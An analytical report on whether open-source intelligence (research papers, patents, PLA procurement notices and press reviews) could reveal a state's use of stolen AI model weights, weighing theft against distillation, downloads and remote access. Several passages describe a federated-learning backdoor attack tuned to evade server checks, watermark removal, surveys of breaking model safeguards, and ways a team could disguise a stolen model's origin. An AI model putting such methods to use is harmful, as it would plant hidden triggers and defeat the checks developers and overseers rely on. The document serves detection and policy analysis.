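# Open-source intelligence on foreign AI research, procurement and hiring, and whether it could reveal the use of stolen model weights

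## What does open-source intelligence on foreign AI look for?

Open-source intelligence is intelligence drawn from material that anyone may lawfully obtain. The term is unrelated to open-source code. Analysts of foreign artificial intelligence read another country's research papers, patents, military purchasing notices and job adverts, follow its researchers' careers, and test the models its laboratories release. Most of the published work in English concerns China and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

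Governments also intercept communications and recruit informants inside foreign organisations, and they usually classify the results. AI companies hold another kind of private evidence in the access logs of their own services. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts the contents of these logs into four groups: what a customer asks for, who owns the account and payment card, where the traffic comes from, and the pattern of requests over time. Outsiders see none of this unless a company chooses to publish it. For example, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes people abusing the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Such a report is an open source, but its readers cannot check the records behind it.

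### The analysts and what they collect

Four organisations account for much of the public work on China. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translates Chinese documents and builds large datasets, including one of PLA purchasing notices. Its Emerging Technology Observatory turns some of that data into free online tools, such as maps of the research literature by field and country. Contributors to the Jamestown Foundation, also in Washington, closely read individual Chinese military articles, tenders and official newspapers and say what they think the text implies. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps databases of AI models and data centres and estimates the computing power, or compute, behind them. Reporters at the news agency Reuters also search papers and tenders, but they quote officials and employees too, some of them unnamed,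 so part of their reporting is not strictly open-source.

Other states study American AI in the same way. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China has collected foreign technical literature for Chinese readers since 1956, and American laboratories and the Pentagon publish a great deal for it to collect.

### Why the weights matter

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values. To answer a question, a program converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of calculations (the model's architecture), and selects the most likely next fragment of text, then repeats the process for each further fragment. These calculations don't require the developer's computers, so someone with a copy of the weights and suitable machines can run the model indefinitely, and the developer can't monitor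 it or switch it off. An ordinary customer, by contrast, sends each request to a machine that the provider controls, and the provider can log it, refuse it or close the account.

The fullest account of why a thief would want model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts. It focuses on frontier models, which match or exceed the most advanced models of their time. RAND argues that the weights are the product of all the expensive ingredients of a model: the training data, the improvements in method, and the compute, which for OpenAI's GPT-4 was an estimated several thousand years of work for a single graphics processor. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture and the compute to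 run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An engineer could leave with the architecture memorised, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights anyway.

Helen Toner (2026), CSET's interim director, estimated in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, so stealing it is "non-trivial but possible". Many safeguards against misuse are built into the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, and a thief can remove them.

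Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights alone give an attacker few insights into how to do AI research. A later RAND report treats those insights as something to protect separately, because they are spread across code, documents and people's expertise. A state that copies one set of weights therefore gets one model, which newer ones will overtake. How much this limits the value of the theft depends on what the state wants to use the model for. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the most valuable targets are models that developers still keep in-house, since a rival could use them for cyber operations or to build its own next generation. Such a theft would be especially hard for outside analysts to identify, because they would have no public version of the original to compare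 with a suspect copy.

### Five routes to a capable model

A foreign ministry or company with an impressive AI system could have come by it in five ways. Analysts can tell these apart only by the traces they leave.

The rival may have trained the model itself. That takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, in buildings that use a lot of electricity and that satellites can photograph. It also requires hiring engineers. The rival can do all this without publishing papers, and the chips and power can be in another country. CNAS lists chip smuggling and remote use of foreign hardware among the ways Chinese developers have made up for export controls, and both put the evidence in a third country's customs records or data centres.

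A much cheaper course is to download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to take. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. A downloader can therefore get fairly close to the frontier without stealing anything. The download leaves almost no public trace, and one person can pass the file to another on a disk. The model's use is easier to see, through the servers that run it and the papers or purchasing documents that name it. Users have little reason to hide the name, because they have usually done nothing wrong.

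Remote access differs because the rival never holds the weights. It pays for a service, openly or through a front, and its requests must reach the provider's machines, so it always leaves traces in the provider's logs and payment records. Disguise makes those traces harder to read but doesn't remove them. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that get round American companies' geographic restrictions. Open-source analysts may find the resellers' adverts, or a tender for access to a named foreign model. They may also notice that a supposedly home-grown service fails whenever the foreign provider has an outage.

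Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies the other model's behaviour without taking its weights. Toner told the Senate committee that it works only as part of a larger training process and cannot "steal" a model wholesale. A distiller therefore leaves traces of its own training run as well as a large number of requests in another company's logs. The finished model may also resemble the one it learned from, but that is ambiguous evidence. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would a developer with limited resources concentrating on the most profitable skills.

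The remaining route is stealing weights that a developer never published. The theft leaves its trace inside the victim's network or building, as several terabytes are sent out over the network or carried out on a drive, and outsiders will not see it. The thief also needs enough chips to hold and run a very large model, which leaves the ordinary evidence of a data centre. But there is no training run to find, and there are no requests to the developer. The most distinctive sign of stolen weights is a capability with no visible effort behind it, but a downloaded model, or one trained in a data centre that nobody has spotted, would look the same.

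A thief would also have good reason not to release the model publicly. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since it lacks the hardware and economies of scale to compete with the original developer on price. If that is right, the most likely users are intelligence services, military laboratories and the state's own AI developers, which tend to publicise their work least. The Cipher Brief describes a "take and transfer" approach in which Chinese developers would distil a stolen model into smaller and cheaper ones. The models released to the public would then have their own weights, and comparing them with the stolen file might show no copying.

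### Signals, likelihood ratios and lag

No single trace settles the matter, so analysts have to weigh them. A signal is an observable fact that is more likely if a given hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a café says it bakes its own bread, but a neighbour suspects it buys the loaves in. A wholesale baker's van at the back door at five in the morning is a signal that the neighbour is right, while fresh bread on the shelf at seven is not, because both kinds of café would have it. Say the neighbour would see the van on 90 mornings in 100 if the café bought its bread, and on 10 in 100 if it baked its own, since the van might be delivering cakes. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

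The ratio does its work by multiplication:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

If one café in four in the town buys its bread, the odds start at 1 to 3 and the van multiplies them by nine, to 9 to 3, a probability of 75 per cent. If only one café in a hundred does so, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the same van raises them to 1 to 11, a probability of about 8 per cent. A rare explanation needs stronger evidence than a common one, and there are four more ordinary explanations to weigh against theft of frontier weights.

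A second sighting of the van the next morning adds little to the first, because if the van is bringing cakes, it will bring them that day too. Multiplying by nine again would therefore be a mistake. Analysts of foreign AI make the same mistake when they count several news stories based on a single tender as separate evidence.

Lag is the time between an activity and its discovery. It includes the time the activity takes to leave a trace and the time someone takes to find that trace. If the café stops baking on 1 March, the van first calls on 2 March, and the neighbour first gets up early enough to see it on 1 June, the trace takes one day to appear and another three months to be found. More analysts can shorten the wait between a notice appearing and somebody reading it, but they can't shorten the delay when a laboratory holds back a paper for a year.

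### Why published evidence sets a minimum

An analyst who finds forty military contracts for AI systems knows that there were at least forty. To estimate the total, the analyst would divide forty by the share of contracts that become public, but nobody outside a secret programme knows that share for it. Published evidence therefore establishes a minimum and gives little indication of the maximum. Similarly, a laboratory's best released model shows only the least that the laboratory can do, because it may have a stronger unreleased one.

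The lower bound is only as reliable as the documents it is based on. A request for proposals, in which a buyer describes what it wants, doesn't show that anything was delivered. An award notice, which names the winning supplier, is stronger evidence. Companies exaggerate in their publicity, so a count that accepts every claim can exceed the true number.

Finding nothing is evidence against a programme, and it is stronger the more likely it is that the analyst would have found signs of one. Suppose a state is so careful that outsiders would find a trace of its programme only 5% of the time, and that misleading traces turn up 1% of the time when there is no programme. The likelihood ratio for an empty search is then 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96, which barely changes the odds that a programme exists.

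### Has any state been caught running stolen frontier weights?

As of early December 2026, no government or AI developer has publicly confirmed that any state is running stolen frontier weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most authoritative source on the question, found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft by anyone as of December 2025, and no confirmed case has become public since.

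Some incidents are easy to confuse with a state's theft of model weights. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, but these were leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral, not thefts by a state. An intruder took technical secrets from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and in January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google employee Linwei Ding of stealing confidential files, many of them about AI chips. Toner cites both as thefts of the knowledge and hardware designs around models. In April 2026 outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model, which let them use the model but is not the same as copying it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, counts this incident among the company's security lapses. The American agencies'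 advisory of September 2026 accuses six Chinese companies of distillation.

The empty public record is reassuring only to the extent that a theft would have come to light. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. That level should keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had said in its August risk report that its current safeguards did not cover state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. A well-resourced state could have taken weights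 without the victim noticing, or the victim could have noticed and kept quiet, and the public record would look the same.

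## What do papers and patents reveal?

Scientists have to explain how they got a result if they want their colleagues to believe it. A paper on a language model usually names the model the team started from, the data it used and the organisations that employ its authors. A patent applicant has to describe an invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. A laboratory may state in either document that it relies on somebody else's model. Analysts have to find the few relevant documents among millions and read them correctly.

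### From millions of records to one methods section

No single index covers the world's research, so CSET and its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) merge several. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the resulting Merged Academic Corpus holds details of more than 280 million articles from five platforms. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes an earlier version with over 260 million publications from six databases. Licences prevent CSET from releasing the raw corpus, so outsiders can use ETO's free tools but can't check the underlying records. International platforms cover Chinese-language journals unevenly, and people who study the PLA also search Chinese databases and the journals' own websites.

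Merging records from different platforms creates duplicates. Two platforms may list the same article, and a team may also publish one study twice, first as an English preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) and later in a Chinese journal. Software detects duplicates by comparing identifiers, titles, authors and dates. This works well for two copies of an English record, but the software can miss a match when a title has been translated, and the analyst then counts one experiment as two.

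The next step is to decide which papers are about AI. ETO's *New features* explains that keyword searches are unreliable because researchers change their vocabulary and an analyst may miss an important term. CSET's data scientists therefore trained a classifier on arXiv, a preprint repository where authors tag their papers by subject. The classifier learns which papers tend to carry the AI tags, then labels papers from other collections.

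One such model, which covered seven AI-related subjects, had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.85. Precision is the share of flagged papers that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant papers that the classifier finds. In a collection with 1,000 AI papers, this model would find 850 and miss 150. It would flag about 1,024 papers in total (850 / 0.83), of which about 174 would not be about AI. F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.75 to 0.86 for language processing, computer vision and robotics taken separately.

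These error rates apply to English text. For Chinese, CSET's *Identifying AI Research* recommends keyword search, so the brittle method is used on the papers that matter most for the PLA. Such errors carry over into ETO's tools. ETO's *Research Almanac*, for example, measures research activity by field using the same merged corpus. Another ETO dataset groups papers and patents into clusters by topic. ETO's *Documentation* for it warns that the language model that writes the cluster titles may invent things, and advises particular caution with single clusters. Misfiling a few per cent of papers hardly affects a comparison of two countries over ten years, but it can easily hide the one paper an analyst needs.

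Analysts then have to work out who employs the authors, which is difficult because one institution may appear under several names. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports improvements to this part of the corpus. Many PLA units also print a five-digit cover number in place of their real name. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists only one address, Unit 96941 in Beijing. The Jamestown Foundation's analyst suggests that the unit may belong to the PLA Rocket Force, which uses numbers beginning with 96, whereas Reuters calls it an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Both could be right, but Reuters gives no basis for its description.

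An affiliation can also make a paper look more military than it is. *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models Based on Chain of Thought* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lists a counter-terrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, among its affiliations. Only one of the five authors, a master's student, works there. The other four are at Xidian University, a civilian institution.

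Finally, analysts need to read the methods section as well as the abstract. The abstract of the Xidian paper refers only to a "large model", so a search of abstracts for American products would miss it. Further in, the paper names OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and gives its price, $1.50 per million tokens of input and $2.00 per million of output. The researchers had the model solve problems step by step, kept examples with correct answers, used those as prompts for more solutions, and trained much smaller models on the results. On simple addition and subtraction problems, the OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 77 to 91 per cent. The accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, one of the small models, rose from 6 to 10 per cent. The paper is clear evidence that the researchers had access to an American service, but it is not evidence of an advanced military system.

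### Three reviews of Chinese documents

In 2026 the Jamestown Foundation and Reuters used this kind of reading to find out how much Chinese institutions draw on American models. They focused on distillation, in which the original model is called the "teacher" and the new one the "student".

*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, Jamestown, 30 July 2026) reviews dozens of academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. Cheung concluded that Chinese researchers deliberately target the step-by-step reasoning of Western models, that some work on avoiding detection, and that many of those who do have ties to the PLA, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The article doesn't give search terms or say how many papers Cheung excluded, so it can't be used to estimate how common any of this is.

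The examples vary in strength. Cheung describes only three cases in which a team with military or paramilitary links trained a student model on the outputs of a named American model. These are the Xidian and Unit 96941 papers, and work with Anthropic's Claude at the North University of China, which has roots in the arms industry. A paper from the PLA's Army Engineering University surveys ways to break models' safeguards, which is evidence of interest but not of use. Engineers at a state-owned electronics group shrank security models to run inside street cameras, but Cheung notes that most such public-security work appears to start from Chinese models.

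Reuters released its own review of more than 80 papers and patents at almost the same time, and AsiaOne reproduced the story as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Jamestown shared the research with Reuters, whose reporters verified the literature and added about two dozen military-linked cases. The two reviews therefore rest largely on the same evidence and don't confirm each other.

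Reuters found that the North University team had used Claude 3 Haiku to write artificial training examples for a program that sorts social media posts. Two of its other examples, as Reuters describes them, involve no American teacher model. Researchers at the National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and a team at the Academy of Military Sciences did the same with a target-recognition model for use at sea. Engineers commonly compress models this way, so a count of military papers on "distillation" will include many that have no connection to OpenAI or Anthropic. MyJoyOnline's version of the story adds that PLA researchers are worried about others copying Chinese models. In January, a team at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to mask the information that a model's public answers reveal.

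The most striking case in both reviews is Unit 96941. According to Reuters, the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code, then trained a domestic model on the resulting summaries to run inside military networks. The abstract, however, proposes training an open-source model on sample outputs from GPT-3.5 so that programmers don't have to send their code to an untrusted third party, as they must with ChatGPT. The resulting model has 350 million parameters (weights), which is tiny by current standards. The abstract does not mention military code, and sending secret code to OpenAI would defeat the stated purpose.

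It is also unclear how original the work was. The abstract follows, almost sentence by sentence, the abstract of *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, which Chia-Yi Su and Collin McMillan of the University of Notre Dame posted in August 2023. The student model is also the same size. The unit may have repeated the American experiment with its own code or with code that was already public. It clearly wanted the abilities of GPT-3.5 on machines it controlled, but it is uncertain how much it took directly from OpenAI.

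In November, Reuters drew on more than 300 documents, including papers, patents, company disclosures, government documents and recruitment notices, for a story that AsiaOne ran as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). The story deals mostly with civilian industry, and several of the papers it cites name the US models used. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents.

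Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. The documents can't settle who is right. A paper can identify the teacher model, but it rarely shows how much of a commercial model's ability came from it.

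### Checking the citations

Cheung makes one claim that bears directly on stolen weights: "In at least one case, concealing a model's origins was an explicit goal." As evidence, Cheung cites a paper by researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and quotes the phrases "anomalous features" and "stealthiness" from it. However, the paper's title is about a backdoor attack in federated learning, which is a different problem from concealing a model's origins.

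In federated learning, many participants train one model without sharing their data. A central server sends each of them the current model, each trains it on private data and returns the changes, and the server averages these changes into a new version. A dishonest participant can try to plant a backdoor, so that the finished model works normally unless its input contains a secret trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a photograph. To guard against this, servers check for changes that differ suspiciously from those of other participants.

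The purpose is clear from an English preprint with the same title, by the same four researchers and a fifth. In *A Knowledge Distillation-Based Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) simulated a round of training with 100 participants, four of them hostile, and found that the hostile participants' changes to the model stood out. They attributed this to the attackers simply relabelling the doctored pictures, which pushes the model in the opposite direction from normal training. They therefore had the attacker's copy of the model learn partly from the softer predictions of the current shared model, so that its changes would look more like the others.

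So the "anomalous features" are signs of tampering, and "stealthiness" means getting past the server's checks. The teacher is the group's own model, which every participant already has, and nobody is trying to disguise its origin. The 2026 Chinese journal version may differ in places, but Cheung's own note on it describes hiding a tampered model. The paper does not support the claim in the text.

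Three of Cheung's other notes appear to have been mixed up in editing. The text attributes an experiment with commands hidden in pictures of tanks and warships to Wang Wen and colleagues, but the matching note cites a paper on attacking watermarks, the hidden marks that help identify a model or its output. The text credits Yin Zhaoyu and colleagues with research on removing watermarks, but their paper in the notes is about classifying text on limited hardware. It credits the North University classifier to Jiang Biyi and colleagues, whose paper in the notes is about hidden commands in military systems. Exchanging the three notes gives every claim a source with a suitable title. The year in the text also differs from the year in the note for six of the fourteen notes, which makes delays harder to measure.

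A smaller problem is that Cheung says the Xidian team manually corrected the weaker outputs of OpenAI's model, but their method filters out examples with incorrect answers.

Cheung's broader finding holds up after these checks, since Chinese researchers with military links did train models on the outputs of American models and published papers saying so. The evidence that they work on hiding a model's origin is weaker than the article suggests, because it comes mainly from the watermark paper, which Cheung attributes to researchers from the PLA's Cyberspace Force and Information Engineering University. Removing watermarks would be useful to someone with a stolen model, but people also study removal to make watermarks more resistant to it.

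### How late the evidence arrives

The best-known case of a military team adapting an American model is ChatBIT. Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built the tool by adjusting an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to answer questions on military subjects. They had described it in a paper that June. Meta's terms forbade military use, but anyone with a copy of the model's weights could ignore them.

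ChatBIT's creators used a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Meta released models of that size in February and July 2023, so the paper appeared 11 to 16 months after the release, depending on which model they used. Reuters reported on the paper almost five months later. The public therefore learned of the weights' military use 15 to 20 months after their release, although the team had not tried to hide what it was using.

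The same calculation works for any paper that names its models. An experiment can't have been run before the newest model it used was released, so the team took at most the time between that release and the paper's publication to run the experiment and publish the results.

| Team | Newest American model named, with release date | Paper | Longest possible lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | o1, September 2024 | November 2024 | 2 months |
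| Xidian University and People's Armed Police | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, September 2023 | May 2024 | 8 months |
| Alibaba | GPT-4o, May 2024 | April 2025 | 11 months |
| ChatBIT | Llama, February or July 2023 | June 2024 | 11 to 16 months |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan | GPT-4o, May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 months |
| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | mid-2025 | about 2½ years |

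The short lags in the table are more informative than the long ones, which may be misleading because a team may choose an old model for its price or to compare its results with earlier work. Cheung estimates that Chinese academic and military journals take one to two years to publish work, and infers that the reviewed papers describe experiments on the frontier models of 2023 and 2024. That estimate is reasonable for slow journals but too long as a general rule. The Shanghai team described its use of o1 within about two months of the model's first release.

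Publication delays vary widely, even within one journal. The journal that published the Xidian paper received it on 2 April 2024 and printed it in May, while another of its articles took about 17 months. The measured delay also depends on which date an analyst uses. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) submitted a paper on defending federated learning to a Chinese computing journal on 17 February 2025. It went online 66 days later but was not printed until 10 February 2026, so using the issue date would add more than nine months to the lag. The gap was longer for Wang and colleagues' backdoor paper, which appeared as an English preprint in August 2022 and as a Chinese article in the journal's third issue of 2026. An analyst who read only the Chinese version would have dated the work more than three years too late.

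Patents take longer to appear than papers on average, but their timing is easier to predict. Patent offices, including China's, normally publish an application 18 months after filing, although a Chinese applicant can ask for earlier publication. If a laboratory obtained a model in January 2025 and filed an application based on it that July, the application would normally be published in January 2027. China keeps patents on defence secrets out of the public register. An application is also weaker evidence than a paper with results, because the applicant need not have built a working system and may describe the "large language model" in general terms so that the patent covers as many products as possible.

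It also takes time for people to notice a paper once it is published. Cheung's article drew attention to the Xidian paper 26 months after publication, far longer than the journal took to publish it. Better search tools could shorten that delay, especially if they covered the full text of Chinese papers, not just the abstracts.

### What a team with stolen weights would have to write

The teams in these reviews had little reason to hide which models they used. The Xidian researchers could publish OpenAI's prices because they were paying customers, and ChatBIT's creators could name Llama because Meta had released the weights. A team that named a model whose weights had never been released would be admitting that it possessed stolen weights, unless it could plausibly have used the model as a customer.

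Some experiments can't be done with ordinary customer access. Customers mostly see the text that a model returns. A few developers also fine-tune models for customers, so a claim to have "fine-tuned GPT-4o" may be innocent, but the model stays on the developer's servers. A customer can't record the activity inside each layer of the network, edit individual weights or run the model on a computer with no outside connection. A methods section that reported doing any of this with a closed American model would be close to an admission that the researchers had its weights.

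A careful team would therefore disguise the model. It could describe the model as "self-developed", or claim to have built it from a well-known open-weight model such as Qwen. It could also claim to have distilled an American model through the ordinary service, which would admit to a lesser and very common offence. False claims like these can leave inconsistencies. The stated hardware may be wrong for a model of the claimed size, or other researchers may start from the same open-weight model and get much worse results. A team that claims distillation may be vague about which version of the American model it used, when and at what cost. If the team released its model, others could test where it came from, but a military laboratory can publish a table of scores and nothing else.

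The easiest way for a team to hide its use of stolen weights is not to name the model, but this is weak evidence of theft because honest teams also omit the name. A company may want to protect its methods, and a military author may not want to admit using a foreign product. Suppose 90 per cent of papers by teams with stolen weights omitted the name, as did 30 per cent of other military papers. The likelihood ratio would be 3, so prior odds of theft of 1 to 99 would rise to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 per cent.

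A paper that relied on a stolen, unreleased model would look like a domestic advance, because the model has no public name, price or release date that a careless author could mention. The team could also choose not to publish, and any resulting fall in its output would need separate interpretation. Papers are therefore a good source on the use of American models that people can buy or download, which authors often admit, but a poor source on the use of stolen ones.

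## What do military procurement notices reveal?

A research team with a stolen model can decide not to publish, but a military unit that wants to buy something has to tell suppliers what it wants before they can quote a price. The PLA posts many of its requests on its procurement website, and some units also post them on their own sites. The buyers often mask names, but they have to state their requirements precisely enough for a supplier they don't know to meet them.

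### One notice, line by line

On 13 July 2026, the PLA's National University of Defence Technology (NUDT) invited suppliers to quote for a small security job. The title of NUDT's *比价文件* (2026) means only "price-comparison document", so analysts need the project number, 2026-YKDZKX-F9047, to tell it from others of the same name.

The buyer calls itself "our unit" and wants a security assessment of "a certain imaging and detection system". Chinese military buyers routinely write "a certain" in place of a sensitive name. This buyer is still easy to identify, because the document is on the university's website and the supplier has to mail the finished work to Changsha, the university's home city.

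The technical requirements are much more specific. The supplier must audit code and documents, scan the system's computers and databases for weaknesses, simulate attacks, and retest everything after repairs. The tests must follow two numbered standards, one for military equipment and one for defence-industry products. The supplier must also help prepare for a design-finalisation review, at which the Chinese military approves a design before production. The imaging system was therefore probably near the end of its development, which an analyst could not have learned from its name. The deadline is 30 days after the contract takes effect. Many buyers also state a budget, which gives analysts a rough ceiling on the size of a project.

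Purchases of AI can look just as ordinary. NUDT's June *比价文件* (2026), a separate document with the same title, describes a teaching system with automated marking, lesson planning and a study assistant that students can use on their phones. Bidders have to state who owns the model services they offer and the scope of the licence, and they may not train models on the university's course materials without permission. The ownership answers would matter to anyone looking for stolen weights, since an honest bidder would have to say whose model it was, but they appear in the bids, which buyers don't normally publish.

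### From request to use

After a military requests a system, it still has to award a contract, take delivery and decide to use the product, and the public record gets thinner at each step. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, reports that in November 2024 a buyer, probably in the PLA, requested a generative AI system that would search online data for early signs of infectious disease. In December the buyer published the bidding results, with the Beijing company Zhongke Wenge in first place. These two documents establish that the buyer wanted the system and that Zhongke Wenge was the preferred supplier, but not that the system worked or that any military doctor used it.

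Also in November 2024, the PLA requested robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and purchasing records in October 2025 but could not find out whether anyone had supplied the robot dogs.

Analysts depend heavily on sellers for evidence of delivery. Haver found that the software company TRS, in its annual report for 2024, listed the PLA's National Defense University and NUDT as customers for its intelligence model. A company report is better evidence of delivery than a tender, but Haver warns that sellers have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do. Evidence of use is rarer still and tends to come from people talking about their work, not from procurement notices. For example, the head of a technical committee at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on two Chinese fighter jets, told a Chinese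 news agency in 2025 that the team was using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

CSET's two collections for 2023 and 2024 contain more than 9,000 AI-related requests but only 2,857 award notices. CSET is missing a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023, a buyer may issue the same request twice, and some buyers never publish the outcome, so the gap does not show that the PLA abandoned two-thirds of its projects.

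### Who wins the contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses the award notices to identify the PLA's AI suppliers. The researchers selected the notices by keyword and with the help of language models, which also extracted the winners, losing bidders and prices. Staff checked a sample by hand. Of 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers then credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies and looked closely at the 338 organisations with two or more contracts.

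Nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations were "nontraditional vendors", which CSET defines as companies that do not report any state ownership. Two-thirds of them started after 2010. The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts in total, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions in the group.

The finding is easy to overstate. If about 250 companies shared 764 contracts, they averaged about three each, and their contracts correspond to only about 27 per cent of the award notices. State-owned companies and research institutions tied to the defence sector still took 11 of the top 15 places on the list. The three-quarters share also excludes the many organisations that won only one contract, because CSET did not classify them.

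The contracts are small. The 2,090 notices that state a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. A contract of that size would pay for a modest server or a software project, but not for training a frontier model.

CSET reports that the number of notices was 16 per cent higher in May to December 2024 than in the same months of 2023, but its own counts, 1,249 and 1,039, give an increase of 20 per cent. The lower figure probably comes from dividing the increase by the later count instead of the earlier one. The error doesn't affect the study's main conclusions, but the growth rate calculated from the counts is better for comparisons with other studies.

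McFaul and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They had no classified documents, so they almost certainly underestimate the total and can't claim that their sample is representative. Chinese corporate ownership is opaque. They did not try to separate truly private companies from state-controlled ones, and they expect that many nontraditional vendors have informal or hidden ties to the state. Award notices also contain less technical detail than requests, which CSET left for another study.

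### The wish list

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, CSET, February 2026) draws on more than 9,000 procurement requests from January 2023 to December 2024. It concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. A language model translated the requests, and the researchers read a large subset themselves, consulting the original Chinese where it mattered.

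Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggested to them that PLA units were trying out prototypes and did not expect every one to succeed. Some requests were surprisingly explicit. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles, and another wanted a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Many requests were for ways to pick out submarines from underwater sound, which they connect with American superiority under the sea.

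According to CSET, the PLA publishes detailed procurement notices because it wants to reach commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry, and a company that has never worked with the military needs a full description. Analysts can also infer some of what the notices leave out, because a unit that already has what it needs, or can order it from a trusted institute, has no reason to advertise.

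The researchers did not count requests by task or technique, because many documents were too vague or covered several tasks at once. In the space section, they could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and they included the doubtful cases. They also say the requests do not show whether any proposal produced a workable system that the PLA adopted.

The requests are also hard for readers to check. They are no longer online, and CSET does not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity, although it invites questions about them. An outsider can occasionally match a description with one in another study. Probasco and colleagues quote a request for a system to "detect early signs and related signals" of infectious disease, and Haver quotes nearly the same words from the November 2024 tender. The two studies almost certainly describe the same notice.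 The match is reassuring about the accuracy of both, but anyone adding their examples together would count the notice twice.

Totals also depend on what counts as AI. CSET includes virtual-reality platforms and data-collection systems if they support AI or autonomous technology. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), from a company that sells data on Chinese organisations, reports 1,617 tenders containing either of two Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligent". Neither CSET's total nor Datenna's measures how much AI the PLA has.

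### Notices that name a language model

Some buyers name the model they want. In the earliest example among the published studies, from October 2024, a PLA buyer asked for GLM models from Zhipu, a Beijing developer, to run on a military office network. The example appears in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which the Republican chairmen of that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee released on 20 November 2026. The inquiry mainly concerned American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, but the committees also examined Chinese military purchasing records.

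DeepSeek soon overtook GLM. Haver counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and defence industry purchasing documents by late May 2025, although several references could come from one document. Cheung and Lau (2025), in the Jamestown article *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of separate documents over six months. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that year that referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. The counts differ because they come from different collections of documents, but Haver also found many more references to DeepSeek than to Qwen or GLM. The Reuters and Jamestown findings are not fully independent, since Jamestown gave Reuters its findings before publication and Reuters could not verify all the tenders.

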